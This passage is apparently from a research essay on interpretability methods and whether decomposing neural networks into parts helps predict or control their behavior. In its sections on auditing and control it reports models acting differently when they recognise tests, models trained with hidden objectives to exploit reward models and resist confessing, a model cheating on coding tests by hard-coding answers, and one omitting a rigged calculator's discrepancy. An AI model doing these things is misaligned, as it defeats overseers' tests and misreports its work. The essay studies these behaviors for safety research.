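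Although the number of components was stable, the components themselves differed between seeds. The directions they read from and write to had an average best-match similarity of about 0.5 across seeds, where 1 means identical. For whole components it was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 with one standard design. The third criterion also held only in part, since a long enough search still found combinations of "irrelevant" components whose removal ruined the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good division has to withstand every such search. They also doubt that there is a single correct division, because networks may allow a range of equally faithful ones.

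Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by tying each component of the weights to a feature in the activations. Using components from one weight matrix of a model with two billion weights, they tested whether a language model could tell which of five texts did not belong to a component. It succeeded 62% of the time for their components and 20%, no better than chance, for those from Bushnaq's method. They also recovered components for the known steps of the Mary and John task. They left out the third criterion because it did not help in their tests. Their components are easier to interpret and work in larger models, but Bushnaq's method has a stricter requirement for what counts as a part.

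### Preferring the shortest explanation

If several ways of dividing a network into parts are faithful to it, we could prefer the one that is shortest to describe. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) build a mathematical framework on this idea in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They require that the explanations of the parts, combined the way the parts are connected, match the network's observed behavior. They then look for ways to rewrite the network with simpler parts without changing what it computes.

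Their example is a network that identifies an animal and its color, with original components that mix the two tasks. The redrawn network has one part for each task. With ten animals and ten colors, a list of combinations needs 100 entries, while two separate lists need 20 in total. The "blue square" feature would usually fail this standard. The autoencoder's training favored that feature because the penalty depends on how many features are active for one input, not on the length of the whole list.

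The shortest explanation may not be unique, as the example with units A and B showed, and its length depends on the language we use. Gauderis and colleagues accept that the quality of an explanation depends on the recipient's goals and abilities, and they let the user decide how much error to tolerate. We have to make these choices before we can use their framework to compare explanations.

### Networks trained to divide

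Engineers can also try to build networks whose parts are easier to find. In 1989 Jay Rueckl, Kyle Cave and Stephen Kosslyn trained a network to report both what a shape was and where it was. It learned better when they reserved some of its intermediate units for each task than when all the units served both. The system described earlier, which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto published in 1991, itself learned which of its networks should do which task. In these cases, dividing the network improved performance because the two tasks had little in common.

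Dividing networks with more general abilities into parts has required a lot of computation. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

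A milder approach gives each unit a position in an imaginary space and penalizes the network for long connections during training. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, report that this made small networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance. They also propose changing the hardware to use fewer but more capable nodes with slower communication between them. They argue by analogy with simple statistical models, which are easier to understand because they limit how inputs interact.

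The staircase light also shows that such limits restrict what a model can compute. One of Seet and colleagues' examples is an additive model, which computes a separate function of each input and adds the results. No additive model can compute the staircase light, because its answers for "both down" and "both up" would have to add up to the same total as its answers for the two mixed positions. The correct answers add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Seet and colleagues accept that a useful architecture must allow some interactions, and they expect localized designs to compete mainly on smaller datasets.

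Success with such networks would show that some trained networks have clear parts. An ordinary network might still lack those parts, even in a less visible form, because the constraint may have led training to a different solution.

### Several right divisions, or artifacts of the tool

Philosophers of biology have long argued that one system can have several correct divisions. In 1970 Stuart Kauffman pointed out that an organism does many things, and that biologists divide it differently depending on which one they want to explain. We divide the heart into chambers and valves to explain how it moves blood. To explain its rhythm, we need the patch of tissue that starts each beat and the fibers that carry the signal, whose boundaries do not match those of the chambers. Neither division is more correct, since they explain different things. Similarly, Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers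 studying networks state the phenomenon precisely enough to know what kind of organization would explain it.

This reply accounts well for some of the disagreements. A researcher who wants to know whether a model recognizes scientists may need a broad feature, and one who wants to know what it outputs about Einstein may need a narrow one. But the reply does not account for the results on seeds and circuits, because Paulo and Belrose changed neither the network nor the question, and Méloux and colleagues held both the behavior and the kind of explanation fixed.

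A critic can therefore argue that whatever changes with the seed reflects the tool rather than the network. This seems right about individual features, because the network didn't change between runs. (If the researchers had retrained the network itself, the differences could have come from the networks, since two networks can have different parts.) The argument doesn't apply to what stays the same, such as Gerasimov's stable features and the subspace that the unstable ones share. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that something is in the network, because every run of the same tool could produce the same artifact. Biologists had this worry about the Golgi apparatus until a different kind of evidence resolved it.

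Méloux and colleagues mention another possible reply. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two divisions of a network are related in this way, asking which is correct may be pointless. Two sets of axes for the same plane are related like this, because we can translate any statement about one into a statement about the other. But two circuits that run through different units predict different results when an experimenter changes one of those units, so researchers should expect to settle that kind of disagreement.

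### What near-decomposability would look like

Simon's near-decomposability, with strong interactions within parts and weak ones between them, gives researchers something more definite to look for than a single correct list. One can measure an interaction by removing two components separately and then together, as Yavuz did for pairs of units. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the components interact. Suppose that removing any one of four components lowers the score for the right word by 1:

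| Removed together | Sum of separate effects | Actual effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 and A2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B1 and B2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Any A and any B | 2 | 2.04 | 0.04 |

These numbers would justify treating the As as one part and the Bs as another, just as the heat flows justified grouping cubicles into rooms. If the interaction were 4 in every row, there would be no basis for this grouping. Backup components would end up in the same group, because removing both does far more damage than you would expect from removing each one alone.

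The result would be convincing only if the same groups appeared with different random seeds and methods, and the pattern held for texts not used to find them. Groups should also affect one another only through a small amount of information, as Simon's rooms do through their average temperatures. To test this, an experimenter could change the activations inside one group while preserving the few quantities it passes on, and check whether the other groups behave as before.

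No study discussed here has shown this for a whole language model. In Yavuz's groups of 12 units, only 22 of 2,112 pairs across the three models interacted strongly. That makes the units easy to study one at a time, but the result reveals no larger parts and covers only a few units at one position in the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that removing the circuit for one task damaged an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit did, which looks worse for near-decomposability.

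This is strong evidence against a model having a separate part for each task, but weaker evidence against it having parts that perform operations many tasks share. A poison that stops a cell from making ATP damages nearly everything the cell does, yet biochemists can still say which enzymes make ATP and how. To test near-decomposability, researchers should therefore group components by how strongly they interact before asking which tasks depend on each group.

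## Whether knowledge of the parts predicts and changes behavior

Researchers can use what they know about a network's parts before they have a complete list of them, just as surgeons replaced heart valves without waiting for physiologists to agree on every way of dividing a heart. We can therefore also judge decomposition by whether people who know some of the parts predict or change a network's behavior better than people who don't.

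Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the results have been very poor and that researchers should have expected this. Their argument, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), has four main steps:

1. AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists study such systems through their higher-level properties. Meteorologists, for example, don't follow single molecules.
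2. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Nobody is likely to compress them into an explanation short enough to grasp, such as a paragraph. If someone could, the model itself could probably be much smaller.
3. Compression loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the cases where risks arise.
4. Researchers should therefore start from representations, which are patterns of activity across many units, instead of from units and circuits.

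The first step mostly concerns how large the parts should be. Meteorologists ignore molecules, but conventional forecasting programs still divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that single components reveal little because models largely keep their behavior when researchers remove whole layers. This inference is weakened by self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the removed ones.

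The second step, like Lillicrap and Kording's argument from compactness, is probably right about a whole model, but people usually want to explain one behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights. The model read a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The model had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. A programmer can use this one-sentence explanation to predict what will happen with other names and to avoid the problem. But the explanation mentions no part of the network, so it shows that a short explanation can be useful, not that researchers need to know about the parts to find one.

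The third step is the strongest. Suppose a description of a model is right about 99.9% of a million requests. If the model does something dangerous on 100 of them, all 100 could be among the 1,000 that the description gets wrong. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is more hopeful. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, recognizing 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help if researchers combine it with other methods. That would catch about 81% of the concepts that matter if dangerous ones are no harder to recognize than the rest, which Hendrycks and Hiscott would deny. But their proposal has the same problem, because a representation of honesty is also a summary that might fail on unusual inputs.

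The fourth step makes less difference than it seems to. To find a representation of honesty, a researcher can run a model on an honest text and a dishonest one, then subtract the second set of activations from the first. If three units have activations (3, 1, 2) for the honest text and (1, 1, 3) for the dishonest one, the difference is (2, 0, −1). Adding this direction to the model's activations, called steering, should make the model more honest. Like a feature, the direction is a kind of part, because it represents one property and experimenters can test its effects. The practical disagreement is over whether to choose a contrast in advance or have a sparse autoencoder learn a long list of directions.

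### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of these two approaches for detecting whether a user was asking a model for help with something harmful. One method was a linear probe, which scores each prompt by a weighted sum of the model's activations. The other used features from a sparse autoencoder, singly or in small groups. Smith and colleagues expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that draws on every activation might learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

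The study used 4,046 prompts for training and tested the methods on 3,850 from different collections. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as an instruction to find synonyms for words in a dangerous request. The test set used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored about 0.999 even on unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Groups of about 20 features fit those examples well but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes using the autoencoder's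 rebuilt activations also scored up to 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder must have discarded some relevant information.

The features still helped the researchers find a fault in their data. One feature that separated the two kinds of prompts well seemed to respond to question marks, and they realized that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, so the probe benefited too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) achieved similar results with simpler methods, both for finding such faults and for classifying text.

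DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these and other disappointing results. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this decision to support their argument, but the study is stronger evidence against one way of finding parts than against parts in general, since the probe that performed best also reads a direction. Like other probes, it doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, but a company that only wants to flag dangerous requests doesn't need to know that.

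### Finding a mechanism and editing it

Knowledge of a model's parts can fail to carry over to a new situation. In a 2023 study, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind examined how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. They found attention heads that attend to the letter of the correct answer and promote it, and proposed that some of these heads track the answer's place in the list, such as second or third. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, this account explained only part of what the heads did. According to AI Frontiers, the work took months, and the identified components performed worse with the random letters.

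Changing the letters was a good test, and the explanation partly failed it. Someone who knew only the original result might have expected the same heads to handle any list of answers in the same way. But the failure also suggests investigating what the heads use besides an answer's position, which is how Bechtel and Richardson expect research on mechanisms to proceed. The objection that the analysis took months is weaker now that researchers have automated parts of circuit analysis.

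The other result concerns editing a model's knowledge. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find where a model stores facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They disturbed the activations for "Space Needle" until the model stopped answering "Seattle", then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers brought the answer back, and changing weights there could make the model give a different city. They seemed to have found both where the fact was stored and where engineers could change it.

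Peter Hase and colleagues then checked whether the layers that mattered most in the restoration test were also the best ones to edit. They found almost no relationship. An edit could work well in a layer where the test showed little sign of the fact. This could happen if information about the Space Needle passes through many layers on its way to the answer, since an edit at any of them could then change the result. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the original fact was, and correctly locating the fact may not identify the best place to edit.

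Some edits use knowledge of what individual units contribute. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) describes removing sensitive information by working out which words a unit promotes, demoting the unwanted ones, and converting the result back into weights. He also says that most current methods still deal with simple tasks and small models.

### Control without an explanation

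When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model never misbehaved in tests that earlier models had sometimes failed. But it had also become much better at recognizing tests, so it might have behaved well for that reason. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions found with sparse autoencoders worked no better.

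In late 2025, DeepMind's team wrote about why it had stopped aiming for nearly complete explanations of networks. It now recommends choosing a measurable task related to a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and steering. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. It also thinks attempts to explain whole networks should continue as one bet among several, and that they too should be judged by their results on tasks.

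The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows that researchers can usefully change a model without knowing how it works. But not knowing how it works also makes the 8% hard to interpret. Subtracting the direction may have only stopped the model from suspecting a test, or it may also have disturbed something else. DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty. Steering can have misleading effects. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

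Medicine has many treatments of this kind. In 1960 Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz reported that people who had died with Parkinson's disease had very little dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Doctors soon tried levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and it made movement much easier for many patients. Knowing what one part of the brain lacked was enough to suggest the drug, although nobody could explain how the striatum helps select and control movements. Many patients develop involuntary movements after years on levodopa, which doctors could not have predicted from the missing dopamine alone. Deep brain stimulation, another treatment for Parkinson's, sends electrical pulses into a small region of the brain and can greatly reduce tremor, yet neuroscientists still disagree about why it works.

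Levodopa's success as a treatment shows that dopamine matters for movement, and a ruthless reductionist might count it as a success for molecular explanation. But a treatment can work even when very little is known about the mechanism, so levodopa's success is weak evidence for any detailed account of what the striatum does. Similarly, success in steering an artificial neural network is weak evidence for any detailed account of how the network works.

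### Audits for hidden objectives

Audits test whether looking inside a model helps people discover something they don't already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that score answers during training, by exploiting their supposed errors. The model had been trained on fictional research papers describing these errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Three of the four teams found the objective. Some used features from a sparse autoencoder, but they could also search the training data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later found that AI agents could do this audit with an autoencoder trained on the fictional papers, but not with one trained without them. The features may therefore have worked partly as a way to search the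 training data.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In this audit, the autoencoder was trained only on general text, but it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it could have inherited knowledge of the fictional papers. AI agents that used it could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that reward models have known errors.

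This is among the best evidence that a model's internal states can help an investigator, though the results depend on which layer is examined. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Agents that could search only the first stage of the training data also found the fictional papers easily without help. The method describes an activation as a whole rather than dividing the network into parts, so its success supports studying internal states more than it supports decomposition.

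Another investigation combined the two approaches. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator that the researchers had rigged. The calculator returned 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. Natural language descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends with 91" at the question competed with a feature for "ends in 92" at the calculator's output, and that the "91" features had more influence. This is a short explanation of one behavior of a very large model in terms of the model's parts. It would be stronger if the researchers had also suppressed the early features and checked whether the model then reported 492.

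Sheshadri and colleagues tested more tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses each time. Here are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behavior |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue, outside a chat | 58.0% |
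| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the investigator supplies | 51.6% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only send text to the model and read its replies. Tools that use activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. In that group, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse on average.

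Sparse autoencoder features helped more in individual cases. On one kind of model that opposed regulating AI, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two of the tools that use only text raised it to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to act on good evidence. One model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, and its features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A low score can therefore mean either that the tool revealed nothing or that the investigator used it badly.

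### Predicting ordinary behavior

Hidden behaviors that researchers implant may be unusually easy to find, because training on one narrow subject leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active although nobody has mentioned it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore studied behaviors that arose without such training, like Gemma's mistake about the function.

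In one study, AI agents read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then predicted whether the change would affect a certain behavior. The right answers came from experiments, where a change counted as having an effect if it moved the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved it by at most 15. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. This held for two models under study and for agents from three companies.

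The tools usually revealed both the cause and the effect, but not the connection between them. In Gemma's case, an investigator might see concepts related to "maximum" and "minimum" as well as the mistaken range, but would have to guess that one led to the other. The natural language autoencoder stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference. These tools therefore identify some of a mechanism's parts but not how they are organized. Circuit explanations are supposed to supply that organization, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test them. They ruled out interventions on the network because these could come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict.

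Their result also makes some earlier successes less impressive. Before Opus 4.6's release, natural language descriptions had helped researchers find out why the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The cause was training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behavior, and could do the same for Fraser-Taliente's other published case studies. A tool can still be valuable if it leads investigators to the right guess among several, but a fair test has to compare it with such guesses.

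Other recent studies suggest that reconstructing activations may be the wrong training goal for these tools. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training. On two other tests, about the period a text came from and the method used to solve a math problem, scores later fell even though reconstruction kept improving. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they scored higher than fluent descriptions with one to four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. A description can score well on reconstruction by identifying the right activation, even if it contains errors.

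Rebuilding a model's activations may not reproduce its behavior either. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that edits trained to imitate the activations from an altered prompt transferred its effect less well than edits trained to match the model's output probabilities. This is a reason to judge tools by how well they predict behavior, as DeepMind's team recommends.

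### Standards for an explanation

One standard comes from debugging software. An explanation of a fault should identify the mechanism responsible, predict what changing it will do, and allow a repair that leaves other behavior alone. Researchers can check this on a limited set of inputs, though not on everything a language model might read. For example, 100 names give 9,900 ordered pairs that could replace Mary and John in a sentence, and a researcher could test them all after a repair. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 doesn't meet this standard, because nobody could predict what else it would change. Correcting the faulty data behind the Russian answers might meet it, although that repair changes how the network is trained rather than a specific part of it.

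A repair can succeed for the wrong reasons, so other standards concern the explanation itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that understanding involves compression, but they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original without being easier to understand. In a second paper from 2025, *Evaluating Explanations*, they collect qualities that philosophers of science have valued in explanations, including accuracy, simplicity, unifying separate findings, and being testable by experiments that could refute them. They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's standard that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that one can't change its details without losing its fit with the evidence. For the sentence about the plumber, "This head carries 'plumber' to 'lead'" is harder to vary than "This head handles context," because replacing "plumber" with "singer" could refute the first, whereas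 the second fits almost any result.

These qualities can conflict, and listing them doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in compact proofs of a network's accuracy, which make this tradeoff measurable. Suppose a small network should pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Someone who doesn't understand the network has to run all 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, to be certain of its accuracy. If the network works by comparing numbers in pairs, a proof might need to check only the 64^2 = 4,096 pairs and set a limit on the errors from everything else. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues wrote many such proofs for small transformers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to better guarantees.

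This partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott's third step. A compact proof covers every possible input, including the rare ones, and its guarantee shows how much the short explanation may have missed. But Gross and colleagues found that small errors the explanation ignored could add up and ruin the guarantee. This problem may be much worse in large models, for which nobody has yet produced useful proofs of this kind.

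### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Most existing comparisons leave out one side's best method. DeepMind tested features without circuits, and Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions. A better experiment would give several teams the same models, time and computing budget. One team would only read conversations, another could also change prompts, a third could use probes and steering, and a fourth could trace circuits and test them.

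The models should have some behaviors that occur naturally and others implanted through different kinds of training. Each team would first predict how the models respond to new prompts, including rare and misleading ones. The teams could run experiments on practice prompts but not on the test prompts. They would then try to remove a behavior, stating beforehand what else their change would affect. The organizers would measure the damage to unrelated abilities and the accuracy of those statements.

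Some behaviors should disappear whenever a model detects that it is being tested, because examining its internals is most valuable when what it says in conversation can't be trusted. The organizers would have to implant these behaviors to know the right answers.

If the team tracing circuits predicted the rare cases better, or caused less unexpected damage, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be wrong about the value of studying parts. They would be right about where to invest if probes and steering did as well with less effort, even if the networks do have parts that someone could eventually explain. The result might also differ between the two tasks, since steering could remove a behavior very well without helping anyone predict when it will come back.
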